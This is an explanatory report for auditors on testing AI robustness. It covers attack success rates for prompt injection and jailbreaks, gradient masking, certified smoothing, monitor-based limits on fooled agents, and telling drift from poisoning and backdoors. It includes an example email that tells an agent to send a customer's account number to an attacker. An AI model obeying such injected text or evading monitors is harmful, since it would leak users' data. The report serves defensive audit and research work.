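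Results also depend on what the testers count. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) reports 14,560 attacks on DeepSeek's software for running agents, of which 5.6% fully succeeded and 68.4% ended in an explicit refusal. A second method of grading the same runs gave almost the same share of full successes, 5.3%, but put partial compliance at 7.3% of runs, compared with 2.0% under the first method. The 5.6% is a share of single runs, while the 96% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash is a share of cases that the attacker broke after repeated tries, so the two figures don't contradict each other.

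Newer models are harder to attack, at least in their developers' own tests. According to Digital Applied (2026), in coding tasks with 200 attempts per scenario, attacks that adapted to the model succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% against the earlier Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 calls it the company's most robust model so far on an external test of indirect prompt injection. Those tests included a fallback used in the company's products, in which the older Opus 4.8 may answer when a filter blocks a request to Fable 5.1. The results therefore apply to the models and filters together, and may differ for a customer whose system lacks the same fallback.

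Comparisons between developers are less reliable. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a test in which Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, planted instructions in 85 recorded tasks from coding and personal agents. The report warns that Gray Swan trained Shade against Claude models, and that replaying a recorded task on a different model can cause unexpected behaviour. Shade may therefore be better at attacking Claude than at attacking other models, which would make the others look safer than they are. A buyer choosing between two models should have both tested on the buyer's own tasks, with an attacker trained equally against each.

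## What evidence shows that a model withstands crafted inputs?

Suppose a company's assistant processes 3,000 randomly chosen customer emails and none of them causes an unauthorised refund. If the true failure rate were f, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − f)^3,000. This chance is 5% when f is about 0.1%, so the company can be 95% confident that fewer than one ordinary email in 1,000 causes such a refund.

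This result is little evidence of how the model handles an attacker, who chooses the email's wording. If one wording in a million fools the model, random tests will probably miss it, as they miss a backdoor's trigger, but the attacker can search for it and then use it every time.

Random testing estimates the first of these quantities, but an auditor of attacks needs the second:

average error = share of inputs on which the model errs

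worst-case error = share of inputs that some permitted change can make the model get wrong

Testers usually can't calculate the worst case exactly because an input can be changed in too many ways. Instead, they search for changes that make the model fail and report how often they found one. This figure is a lower limit on the true rate, since a better attacker might succeed on inputs where the testers failed.

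### What makes a test credible

A credible test starts from a written threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides a threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For the invented bank, it could describe a thief who has 200 stolen cards and wants to spend at least €300 on each. The thief knows which inputs the fraud model uses but sees only whether a payment goes through. The thief can choose the amount, time and type of shop, and can make five attempts per card. The bank can then make a testable claim, such as that it stops 70% of these payments. If a tester succeeds only by making 50 attempts per card, that doesn't refute the claim, but the auditor should ask why the bank expects thieves to stop at five.

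The threat model should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. Cryptographers publish their methods and keep only a key secret. Carlini and colleagues accept small secrets of this kind if the owner can easily replace them and nobody can work them out by querying the system. A fixed limit on payment size fails the second condition, since thieves can find it with a few test payments.

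The testers also have to adapt their attack to the defence. Suppose the bank rounds every amount to the nearest €100 before scoring it. A tiny change in the amount then usually has no effect on the score, so an attack that relies on the model's slopes to choose its changes fails. But the thief can still change the score by paying €100 instead of €900. This problem is called gradient masking, and it makes a vulnerable model look robust.

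Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list signs of it that an auditor can look for in a test report:

| Result in the report | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| An attack with full knowledge of the model does worse than one that only submits inputs | Extra knowledge cannot hurt, so the stronger attack has probably got stuck |
| An attack that takes many small steps does worse than one that takes a single step | The longer search should do at least as well |
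| Random changes find errors that the attack missed | The attack is searching badly |
| Much larger changes hardly raise the success rate | A larger limit gives the attacker more options |
| Success stays below 100% when there is no limit on the change | An attacker could then replace the input with one that the model is known to get wrong |

A single success rate can also mislead, because it depends on how much the testers allowed the attacker to do. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends plotting two curves, one of success against the size of the change to the input and one of success against the attack's strength, measured in search steps or queries. The table shows invented results for two fraud-detection models. The testers altered the same randomly chosen frauds to try to get them past each model.

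| Attempts allowed per fraud | Model A: frauds that got through | Model B: frauds that got through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 6% |
| 10 | 9% | 11% |
| 100 | 31% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 14% |

Model A would look safer in a report that stopped at ten attempts, but model B is much safer against a gang that can spread 1,000 attempts over hundreds of cards. Model A's rate was still rising when the test ended, so its true rate may be higher than 68%. Model B's rate levelled off, either because the model resists further attempts or because the attack got stuck. The auditor should check the warning signs before concluding that the model resists further attempts.

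If the testers started from 200 randomly chosen frauds and got 28 past the model, the attack's success rate on similar frauds is 14%, with a margin of error of about five percentage points. That margin doesn't cover attacks the testers didn't try.

### Faulty and abandoned testing tools

Even a well-chosen attack can give a false result if it is poorly implemented. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) compared 102 attacks on nine image classifiers. They scored each attack by how close it came to the best result any of them achieved, with 100% as the maximum. One well-known attack scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another on the same set of images. These gaps often came from small details, such as how many times the attack restarted its search. A company that used the weaker version would have overestimated its model's robustness without making an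 obvious mistake.

An auditor can check an attack tool by running it on a model with a known weakness. If the tool rarely fools an undefended model that other tools fool easily, its failure to fool a defended model is only weak evidence that the defense works.

Tools for testing robustness can also fall out of maintenance. In *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026) examined 28 projects on GitHub. On 21 January 2026, five were active, 22 had had no changes to their main code for 180 days, and one was archived. They estimate a median of about 41 months before a project becomes inactive. Popularity was a poor guide to whether a project was still active, since the inactive ones included CleverHans, which had more than 6,400 stars.

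A tool that is no longer updated will lack newer attacks and may stop working with current machine-learning software. It may still work, though, and its unchanged code makes an old test easier to repeat. Most of the 28 tools focus on evasion of deep-learning models, and support for language models is more limited. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend recording the tool's exact version, its maintenance status and the software it ran with. An auditor needs these details to repeat the test.

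### Defences that passed and then failed

Researchers have repeatedly broken defences that had passed their designers' own tests. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018. The designers claimed, without mathematical proof, that these defences withstood attackers with full knowledge of the model. Seven relied on gradient masking, and the researchers defeated six of these completely and one partially while staying within the designers' own threat models. The other two trained the model on adversarial examples. The claims for one of them held up, although the model classified only 47% of images correctly under attack.

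Designers responded by testing with adaptive attacks, but this was not enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated all 13 defences they selected, almost all of which had passed an adaptive test. The designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. The successful attacks were simpler than the designers' and used only well-known techniques. An auditor therefore can't rely on the word "adaptive" in a report. The report should explain which part of the defence each attack was meant to defeat.

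In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences meant to protect language models against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own safety rules. In the original evaluations, attacks on most of these defences had success rates near zero, but stronger adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Many designers had tested their defences on fixed collections of known attacks, and Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-perfect results on such collections were often among the easiest to break.

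Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, rather than how few resources an attacker would need. Their results therefore don't mean that an ordinary criminal would succeed 90% of the time. They also consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks. But when a near-zero attack success rate comes from testing against a public list of attacks, an auditor should treat that test as a minimum check.

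### What a certificate guarantees

A certified defence comes with a proof that no change to an input below a certain size can alter the model's answer, even if the change comes from an attack that nobody has invented yet. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes a method that works with any classifier, however large.

The system makes many copies of an input and adds random noise to every feature of each copy. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The model classifies all the copies, and the system returns the most common answer. Suppose there are two classes and the winning one has a probability of at least p, which must be above one half. The certified radius is then:

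R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, then R = 0.25 × Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. A change δ cannot alter the answer if its length, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …), is below 0.32.

The proof considers the worst model that would still give the winning class a probability of p. If an attacker moves the input by a distance r, that model's probability falls to:

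Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

In the example, a move of 0.16 lowers it from 90% to about 74%, and a move of 0.32 lowers it to 50%, where the answer can change. Every other model with the same p does at least as well.

The system has to estimate p by sampling. Random sampling is enough here because the defender, not the attacker, draws the noise. If 3,000 noisy copies all receive the same answer, the defender can be 95% confident that p is at least 99.9%, by the same calculation as for the 3,000 emails. With σ = 0.25, that gives a radius of 0.77.

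For an image, a radius of 0.32 covers a change of about 82 of the 255 brightness levels in one pixel, or 8 levels in each of 100 pixels. The certificate applies only to the input that was tested and only to the system that adds noise and takes the vote. It shows that small changes will not alter the answer, but the answer may still be wrong. The system may decline to answer if the vote is close, and an attacker can sometimes force it to decline. An auditor should ask what happens to the cases it declines.

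Accuracy falls as the guaranteed radius grows, because the added noise hides more of the information in the input. The table gives Cohen and colleagues' results on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, using the best noise level for each radius.

| Radius | Correct with a certificate of at least this radius | Correct without any attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
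| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

These figures date from 2019. The computing cost was also high, since each certificate used 100,000 noisy copies and took 110 seconds.

The bank's main difficulty is the size of the change. Suppose it scales its inputs so that €200 counts as one unit. A radius of 0.32 then covers a change of up to €64 in the amount, if nothing else changes. A thief who pays €100 instead of €900 changes the amount by €800, or four units. To cover that with p = 0.9, the bank would need noise with a standard deviation of about €624, which would hide most of the information the amount provides about fraud.

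The bank's inputs also mix numbers, such as the amount, with categories, such as the type of shop. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that separate certificates for the two kinds of input can't simply be combined, because an attacker might stay within both limits and still change the answer. The paper derives a joint certificate and tests it on pictures with text and on a table of mixed data.

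### Why certificates don't carry over to prompt injection

A small change to a photograph doesn't change its meaning, so it makes sense to require a model to give the same answer. With prompt injection, the attacker may write the whole email that an assistant reads. A certificate that the assistant's answer will stay the same when up to ten words are changed doesn't cover an added paragraph, and one that covered any number of changed words would require the assistant to give every email the same answer.

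The number of changed words is also a poor measure of how much a text has changed. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model can resist a limited number of word substitutions and still be vulnerable to a paraphrase. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports a similar weakness in models that score texts, as a CV screener does. Training these models to withstand word swaps did not reliably protect them against inserted content, and sometimes made them more vulnerable to it.

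Researchers have adapted smoothing to jailbreaks, but the guarantee depends on how jailbreaks respond to altered characters. SmoothLLM randomly alters characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote. Its original certificate assumes that a jailbreak always fails once enough of its characters have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found that this "rarely holds in practice". In one of their tests on Llama 2, the fitted attack success rate was still about 10% after ten characters had changed, and it levelled off at about 4%.

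One proposed certificate allows for a small chance that an attack succeeds, estimated from known attacks. This is more realistic, but it gives up the main advantage of a proof, because the estimate no longer applies if someone invents a jailbreak that still works after more of its characters are changed. An auditor would have to ask which attacks the estimate came from, as with an ordinary test.

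### Limiting what a fooled model can do

Nobody can yet prove that a language model will ignore every injected instruction, so stronger guarantees come from the software around it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) recommends restricting an agent that has read untrusted text so that the text cannot trigger any harmful action. The paper says general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models.

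*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves when such limits prevent leaks. The computer-checked proofs compare an agent with an imaginary one that has the same task and permissions but never obeys injected text. The real agent is secure if an injection can make it reveal only what the imaginary one would also reveal. In one example, an agent looks up a customer's account number and then reads an email that tells it to send the number to an attacker's website. If a monitor withdraws the agent's web access as soon as the agent reads the email, the monitor blocks the request even if the model obeys the instruction.

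If the monitor withdraws the tool only after the agent has read both the email and some private data, the agent can send the data before the tool is withdrawn. Human approval has a similar weakness. Suppose an employee approves a reply to a customer, and the system records only that the agent may send one message. An injected instruction can then make the agent use that permission to send something else. The system should therefore tie the approval to the exact text and recipient.

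Dongol's main theorem assumes that trusted software fixes the agent's plan before the agent reads anything untrusted, and that each injection triggers only one action. The theorem covers leaks but not other harm, such as deleted files. A monitor that blocked everything would also count as secure, so someone has to test separately whether the agent can still do its job. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) offers machine-checked guarantees for a broader range of agents, including ones that write code. It also warns that deliberate exceptions in leading systems are hard to audit. An auditor should ask for a list of these exceptions and the people who approved them.

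These limits are easier to test than the model. The auditor can replace the model with a short program that always obeys the attacker and attempts every forbidden action. If the monitor refuses them all, that result holds however easily the real model is fooled. The monitor follows fixed rules, so one test of each rule can remain valid until someone changes the software or its permissions.

### What to ask for

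An auditor needs records of the tests and of the measures that limit an attack in live use.

| Request | What to check |
|---|---|
| Threat model | Whether the owner wrote it before the tests, and whether it includes changes that real attackers can make |
| Test scripts and raw results | Whether a repeated sample gives the same results, and whether the file includes every run |
| Details of the testers | Whether they built the defence, who chose them and who could edit their report |
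| Retests | Whether the owner tested each new version before release, using new attacks as well as old ones |
| Rate limits | Whether they count attempts across linked cards or accounts |
| Query logs | Whether staff can find a series of similar inputs spread over many accounts |
| Limits on actions | Whether the system blocks forbidden actions when the model attempts them |
| Incident drills | How long staff took to notice a simulated attack, block it and restore safe operation |

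Independent testing matters because designers find it hard to attack their own work wholeheartedly, as the 13 defences broken in 2020 suggest. But designers also know where a defence is likely to be weak, so testers should interview them and have access to the code.

Retests need new attacks because old ones mainly show whether known flaws have returned. The bank retrains its model every month, so a full test of each version may cost too much. It could run an automated test monthly and hire outside testers once a year and after any major change, provided it writes down what counts as major.

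An auditor can use a drill to estimate the harm a slow response would cause. In the earlier example, thieves behind 5,000 frauds a month found a pattern that the model caught only 10% of the time instead of 80%. The bank would miss about 117 more frauds than usual each day until it reacted. If staff took ten days to block the pattern in a drill, the bank could miss more than 1,100 additional frauds in a real attack.

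The draft standard prEN 18282, from CEN and CENELEC, covers many of the same topics. Clause 11, on testing, has headings for the events in a system's life that trigger testing, the choice of relevant attacks, test design, assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, red-team testing and acceptance criteria. Clause 12 adds documentation of the tests. Clause 11 has no separate heading for the testers' independence, query logs or incident drills. Query logs and incident drills fit better in clause 10, which has headings for detecting and responding to evasion.

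The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation", which covers altered photographs but not a payment cut from €900 to €100. Its definition of model evasion has no such limit. An auditor using the draft should check that the provider's list of relevant attacks includes large changes that a real attacker could make.

### Are red-team exercises worth the cost?

In a red-team exercise, people try to break a system as a real attacker would. The best argument for hiring them is that they find flaws that automated tests miss. Nasr and colleagues held a competition with more than 500 participants, who together succeeded in every one of a selected set of scenarios, while an automated attack succeeded in 69%. The comparison somewhat favours the people because it counts a scenario as broken if any one of them succeeded, but a company also faces many attackers, only one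 of whom has to succeed.

An attack exercise can reveal flaws but can't prove that there are none. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works. A company could also hire a weak team, give it two days and present the clean report as proof of safety.

The objection is correct, but it applies to every test of robustness, including automated ones, so testers should report their effort along with the result. A clean report from five experienced testers with the code and six weeks is much better evidence than one from two people with only a login and an afternoon. The auditor should also ask which attacks failed, since a report that lists only successful attacks doesn't show how thoroughly the team searched.

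Hiring two teams that work separately can give a rough idea of how many flaws remain undiscovered. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws and the other finds 15, of which 12 are the same. The second team found 60% of the first team's flaws. If it found 60% of all flaws, there are about 25 in total, and the teams have found 23 of them. If they had only three flaws in common, the same calculation would give about 100 flaws, of which 68 were still unknown, so a small overlap is a clear warning. The estimate is usually too low, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws and miss the hard ones, so even a large overlap doesn't show that the search is complete.

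## How can an auditor tell drift, poisoning and attack apart?

Suppose the bank releases a retrained fraud model on 1 March and later finds that recall in March was about 60% instead of 80%. If thieves have simply changed their methods, the bank should retrain on recent data. If someone poisoned the training data, retraining on more of it could make the model worse, and the bank should return to the previous model. If thieves are crafting payments to get past the model, the bank should first block the pattern and limit their attempts, because they may find a way past the next model too.

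*AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, calls it "crucial" to distinguish drift from poisoning. It suggests that slow changes are more likely to be drift and abrupt ones an attack. That rule helps little when a bank replaces its model once a month, because any change introduced in training will appear as a sudden jump on release day. Two of the guidance's own examples of drift, a switch from miles to kilometres and a company merger, are also abrupt. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes how attackers, for their part, could shift a model gradually by adding poison over time.

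### Testing both models on both sets of payments

An auditor can narrow down the cause by testing two models on two sets of payments. The bank used the old model in February and released the new one on 1 March. The old payments are from October, and the new ones are from March. The bank kept the October payments out of both models' training data. The table gives recall for three possible outcomes.

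| Model | Payments | The world has changed | The training has changed | The new model fails only on new payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Old | New | 62% | 79% | 79% |
| New | Old | 79% | 61% | 79% |
| New | New | 63% | 60% | 60% |

If fraud has changed between October and March, both the old and new models do well on October's payments and badly on March's. In that case, the retraining did not cause the fall in recall, and going back to the old model would leave recall at 62%. The new model is hardly better, perhaps because its training data ended before many of the new frauds occurred.

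If the training has changed, the old model still catches 79% of March's frauds, while the new one does badly even on October's. Returning to the old model would then immediately restore almost all the lost recall. If the old model caught 80% of October's frauds and 70% of March's, while the new one caught 70% and 60%, that would suggest that both the world and the training had changed.

The auditor should set both models' thresholds to give the same false-positive rate. Otherwise a higher threshold in the new model could lower recall even if it separates fraud from honest payments as well as the old one. Investigators must also have checked the payments the bank blocked, or a random sample of them. Without those checks, nearly all the confirmed frauds would be ones the live model let through, so whichever model was live would look worse.

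The bank has had all the October labels since 30 December, so it could have tested the new model, which has a recall of 61%, on October's payments and decided not to release it.

### Where the comparison fails

False labels in the test data can make poisoning look like a change in the world. Suppose thieves behave as before and the model still catches 8,000 of 10,000 frauds, but a gang falsely disputes 3,400 honest payments in March. The bank now counts 13,400 frauds, of which the model flagged about 8,030, so measured recall falls to 60%. Both models look worse on March's payments, and retraining on recent data, the obvious response, would teach the next model the false labels. To rule this out, investigators should check a sample of the missed "frauds". They need independent evidence, such as where the goods went, because a customer who lied in a dispute may also lie on the phone.

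A backdoor can produce the results in the table's last column. October's payments don't contain the trigger, and the old model never learned it, so only the new model does badly, and only on new payments. But the same results could also come from thieves who studied the new model after its release, or from a change in the data feed that affects only the new model.

Most backdoors would probably leave all four figures almost unchanged. If the trigger always works, thieves would have to use it in a quarter of all frauds to lower recall from 80% to 60%. If they used it in 1% of frauds, recall would fall only to 79.2%, which is within the margin of error even with 10,000 confirmed frauds. A backdoor that nobody has used yet does not affect recall. The comparison also misses poison that was already in the old model, so the auditor should repeat it with a model from several months earlier.

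### Natural change or evasion?

If both models do badly on March's payments, the auditor should first trace some inputs to their source to rule out a faulty data feed. The auditor should then find out whether thieves changed their methods for reasons unrelated to the model, such as a new scam becoming popular, or chose payments because the model lets them through, though both can be true at once.

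The bank missed about 4,000 frauds in March instead of the usual 2,000. Suppose 1,500 of the extra 2,000 came from 30 groups of accounts that shared devices or delivery addresses. Suppose two-thirds of them also followed a series of small or declined payments that differed in one detail, compared with a tenth of the frauds missed in earlier months. Evasion would then be more likely than a general change in fraud methods. A general change would be more likely if the extra frauds were spread over thousands of unrelated cards and shops, with no more test payments than usual.

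The comparison with earlier months matters because gangs have always linked accounts and tested stolen cards, if only to see whether the cards work. Finding no signs of probing is weaker evidence than finding some, because a thief who prepared the attack on a substitute model needs few test payments.

Software can help find linked accounts, but its training data may already contain fraud. *Feature-Context Consistency* (2026) trained a detector to treat a set of accounts as legitimate, though some were fraudulent. When 10% of those accounts were fraudulent, the detector still caught at least 92% of Sybil accounts, which are fake accounts controlled by one person. On one of the two datasets, however, its detection of accounts that disguised their connections fell from 80.5% to 39%. A clean result from such software therefore doesn't prove that the accounts are unrelated.

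### Poisoned labels or an honest fault?

If the new model does badly on both sets of payments, the auditor should compare the two models' training data and list every label that changed, who or what changed it, and when. For example, 3,000 payments labelled "fraud" in the old training set might be labelled "honest" in the new one. The table shows how the circumstances of that change could point to different causes.

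| | Suggests an honest fault | Suggests poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Source | An import job that handles all disputes | One employee's account, or a group of new customers |
| Timing | Starts with a software release | Starts when an account gains access, or just before the data for retraining are collected |
| Cases affected | All kinds of payment | Payments that resemble one gang's later thefts |
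| Beneficiary | Nobody in particular | Someone who can profit from the model's mistakes |

None of these signs is conclusive. An employee may have misunderstood a new instruction, and an attacker may have tampered with the import job. Retraining with the 3,000 labels corrected can show that the labeling errors caused the fall, but not whether anyone intended it.

Statistical checks on the data have the same limit. *Privacy Preserving Machine Learning Workflow* (2026) proposes a check for federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. The check looks for unusual updates and is meant to catch both deliberate attacks and participants whose data have drifted or contain labelling errors. To establish intent, an auditor needs other evidence, such as access logs, messages and payments to the people involved.

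Tracing tools can at least show investigators where to look. *UTrace* (2024) ranks suppliers of training data by their responsibility for a particular error. Its tests covered ten kinds of poisoning, mostly with ten suppliers, one to four of them malicious. Some supplier always ranks first, even when the error is ordinary, so an auditor should ask how high a score must be to count as suspicious.

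For an assistant that searches documents, the auditor can run the same test with the old and new document collections in place of the two sets of payments, asking the same questions each time. If both models give the refund as €50 with the old collection and €500 with the new one, the documents are the cause. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a tool for finding the responsible texts. It examines the texts most relevant to the question, picks out the poisoned ones, and repeats the search until it finds no more among the top results.

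### Can a drift detector make the distinction?

Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, pointed out that existing detectors could not distinguish real drift from false data designed to imitate it. They separated isolated false records, which an outlier filter may catch, from groups of false records that form a consistent pattern and look like a real change. Their detector learns what normal data look like and is designed to be less sensitive to corrupted records. But they assumed that hostile records are usually only a small part of the data.

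More recent work is better at distinguishing types of drift, but not necessarily their causes. *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) presents a monitor that separates concept drift from covariate shift. In 40 runs on artificial data, the monitor raised no false alarms, missed no drift and identified the type correctly every time. The distinction can save work, because retraining when only the inputs had changed used 2,000 labels and improved accuracy by just 0.2 percentage points.

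Oda did not test the monitor against attackers. Like concept drift, false labels change the recorded relation between inputs and outcomes, so the monitor would probably classify poisoning as concept drift and recommend retraining. The monitor needs labels to detect concept drift, and when Oda delayed them, it detected the drift later by the same amount.

Different causes can look alike in the data. In an experiment simulating evasion, Solozobov relabelled more and more frauds as legitimate until the recorded fraud rate fell to 0.2%. Monitors that used only inputs and scores detected nothing in any of the five periods. The same altered records could equally represent poisoned labels. Counting the fraud labels would have revealed the fall but not what caused it.

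### How quickly should the bank retrain?

Fast retraining helps against drift but gives the bank less time to find poisoned data. If a new fraud method lowers recall to 60%, the bank misses about 2,000 more frauds for each month it delays retraining to review the data. But if it retrains every night on the day's disputes, a false dispute can influence the model before anyone has investigated it.

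A model that refuses to learn from unfamiliar data could never adapt to real change, as Korycki and Krawczyk note. Learning mainly from unfamiliar data is risky too. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) found that retraining a malware classifier on the most unusual files can let poisoned data into the training set. They also found that crafted files can fool a classifier and its drift detector together, though larger alterations sometimes trigger the detector.

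The danger is greatest for models that learn from each new batch and keep no old examples. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025) studied attackers who could alter only the current batch and knew nothing about the model. They could still damage both what the model had already learned and its ability to learn new tasks. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026), however, proves that with a defence that checks each task against earlier ones, learning still converges if the number of poisoned tasks grows more slowly than the total. This guarantee might cover a few months of poisoned data, but not a gang that files false disputes every month.

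The bank can combine several measures to reduce the conflict:

- **Quarantined data.** New labels wait until staff have checked them. Holding everything for two months could cost 4,000 missed frauds, so the bank could release independently confirmed frauds early and hold disputes from new accounts longer. A fixed rule against the new fraud method can protect customers in the meantime.
- **A fixed, trusted test set.** Investigators verify its labels, and no automated feed can change it. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, use a similar idea during training, comparing participants' updates with a reference from a small vetted dataset. A fixed set contains no new kinds of fraud, so the bank should add a second, more recent set instead of replacing the first.
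- **Staged release.** The new model first runs in shadow, scoring payments while the old model still makes the decisions. Solozobov describes this as standard practice at large payment processors. If the new model's recall were 60%, it would let through at least 2,000 frauds a month that the old model flags. Investigators already phone the customers behind those flags, so the bank would notice within days. It could next let the new model decide 5% of payments, which would limit the damage to about 100 extra missed frauds a month.
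- **A restorable earlier version.** The bank needs the old model's threshold and the code that prepares its inputs as well as its parameters. A drill can show how long the switch takes.

NSA also recommends that anyone who changes the data sign the change, and that training stop if the database fails a certificate check. Like the label log, these measures expose tampering inside the bank but not false disputes.

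*FRAME* (2025), a risk questionnaire, asks how often the owner retrains the model and how thoroughly the training data is validated. An auditor should read the two answers together, since daily retraining with basic checks is much riskier than daily retraining on verified labels. The auditor should also look for releases that skipped the quarantine or the shadow period. Staff are most likely to skip them when losses are rising, and an attacker may be able to cause that rise.

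### What the bank must have kept

By the time the March labels are complete, the bank has released two or three more models. If it has overwritten the earlier ones, nobody can make the comparison.

| Record | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| Each released model, with its threshold and input-preparation code | To test the old and new models under the same conditions |
| A snapshot of each training set, with the labels as they stood that day | To find the labels that changed between two models |
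| Each payment's inputs as the model received them, with the score and model version | To repeat the scoring and find out which model made each decision |
| The history of each label | To find out who changed it and when |
| Dates of changes to software, data feeds and fraud rules | To check for an honest fault |

The inputs must be the original values, because a figure such as the number of payments in the past 24 hours may come out differently if staff recalculate it months later from a corrected database. Storage need not be a serious obstacle, since a million payments a month, with 400 four-byte numbers each, take up about 1.6 gigabytes. Privacy is a better reason to limit retention, because payment records are personal data. The bank should set a retention period that covers the 60 days for disputes, the time for an investigation and at least one full audit cycle.

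ETSI EN 304 223 requires version control and an audit trail for models, datasets and prompts, but sets no retention period. Owners must also securely delete "applicable data and configuration details" when they decommission a model. If the bank treats every replaced model as decommissioned, it could destroy the evidence while trying to comply. Its policy should therefore state that a replaced model stays in a restricted archive until the retention period ends.

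Insiders may also have a reason to alter these records. In *Who Audits the Auditor?*, Wang (2026) describes a scenario in which a finance director deletes fraud alerts before anyone else sees them. Wang proposes recording each score, its explanation and the approval on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single administrator can rewrite. The bank could get part of this protection more simply by sending a daily hash of its logs to an outside party. Neither method would reveal a false score if someone had tampered with the model before the system recorded the score.

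An auditor can test the archive without waiting for an incident. They pick a few dozen payments from different months, load the model version named in the log for each one, and score the stored inputs again. If the new scores don't match the original ones, the bank should find out why while the staff who built those models can still explain them.

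## How much access does an auditor need, and what if a vendor owns the model?

An auditor needs a copy of the model and its records to score archived payments again. A bank that trained its own fraud model can provide both. A shop that rents a language model for its customer-service assistant has only some of the records and no copy of the model, because the vendor runs the model on its own servers and the shop just sends requests and receives answers.

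### Three kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) applies the terms for an attacker's knowledge to auditors. With black-box access, an auditor can only query the model. White-box access adds the parameters, the model's internal activity as it computes an answer, and the ability to fine-tune it. The paper adds outside-the-box access, which covers records of how a developer built and deployed the system, such as code, training data and internal test results.

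| | Queries only | The model's internals | Records of development and use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Can establish accuracy on the auditor's own test cases, but not on the cases the live system receives | Can establish whether the parameters changed, but not whether the world did | Can establish how inputs, scores and known outcomes changed, but not the outcomes of cases nobody checked |
| Data poisoning | Can confirm a trigger the auditor already suspects, but cannot rule out others | Can reveal some backdoors through scanning, but cannot rule out the rest | Can establish where data came from and who changed it, but not whether an authorised source lied |
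| Adversarial attack | Can prove that an attack works, but not that no better one exists | Can support stronger attacks, but cannot establish whether anyone is using them | Can reveal past attempts and existing defences, but not how the model handles a new attack |

An auditor checking only for drift learns a lot from the logs but little from the parameters. Both are useful when checking for poisoning. For attacks, access to the model's internals allows more demanding tests. Testers can alter the model's internal activity directly instead of searching for an input that has the same effect. If the model still behaves safely, that is stronger evidence of safety than a failed search through inputs, although Casper and colleagues describe this method as an active area of research.

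Queries also test all the parts of a system at once. If the shop's assistant ignores an instruction hidden in an email, the auditor can't tell whether the model or a filter in front of it blocked the attack. If the vendor later changes the filter, the result may no longer hold.

Vendors can also reduce the access that customers already have. Some have provided the probability of each token, a form of "grey-box" access that helps testers improve an attack step by step. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, doesn't provide these probabilities or let customers set the temperature, which controls how much the answers vary at random. A company whose tests relied on either has to redesign them before switching to this model.

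### The case for limits

Developers have good reasons to restrict access. The parameters are a large part of what an AI company sells, and a leak could give them to competitors or to people who would misuse them. Training data and logs often contain personal information.

Some companies have also argued that auditors don't need deeper access. While lobbying on the draft AI Act in 2021, Google said there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. It is reasonable for accuracy on ordinary cases, since code reveals little about how a trained model behaves, but much weaker for backdoors, which ordinary test inputs almost never trigger.

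One proposed compromise is for auditors to send their test programs to the developer, which runs them on its own servers and returns the results. In one version, the auditor first builds the tests using a mock model and mock data. But the results can still leak secrets. For example, an auditor who receives a parameter multiplied by a known internal value can recover the parameter with a single division. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a procedure in which developers can object to particular requests and someone rules on the objections. They consider it an unsolved research problem to design an interface that is both secure and flexible enough for auditing.

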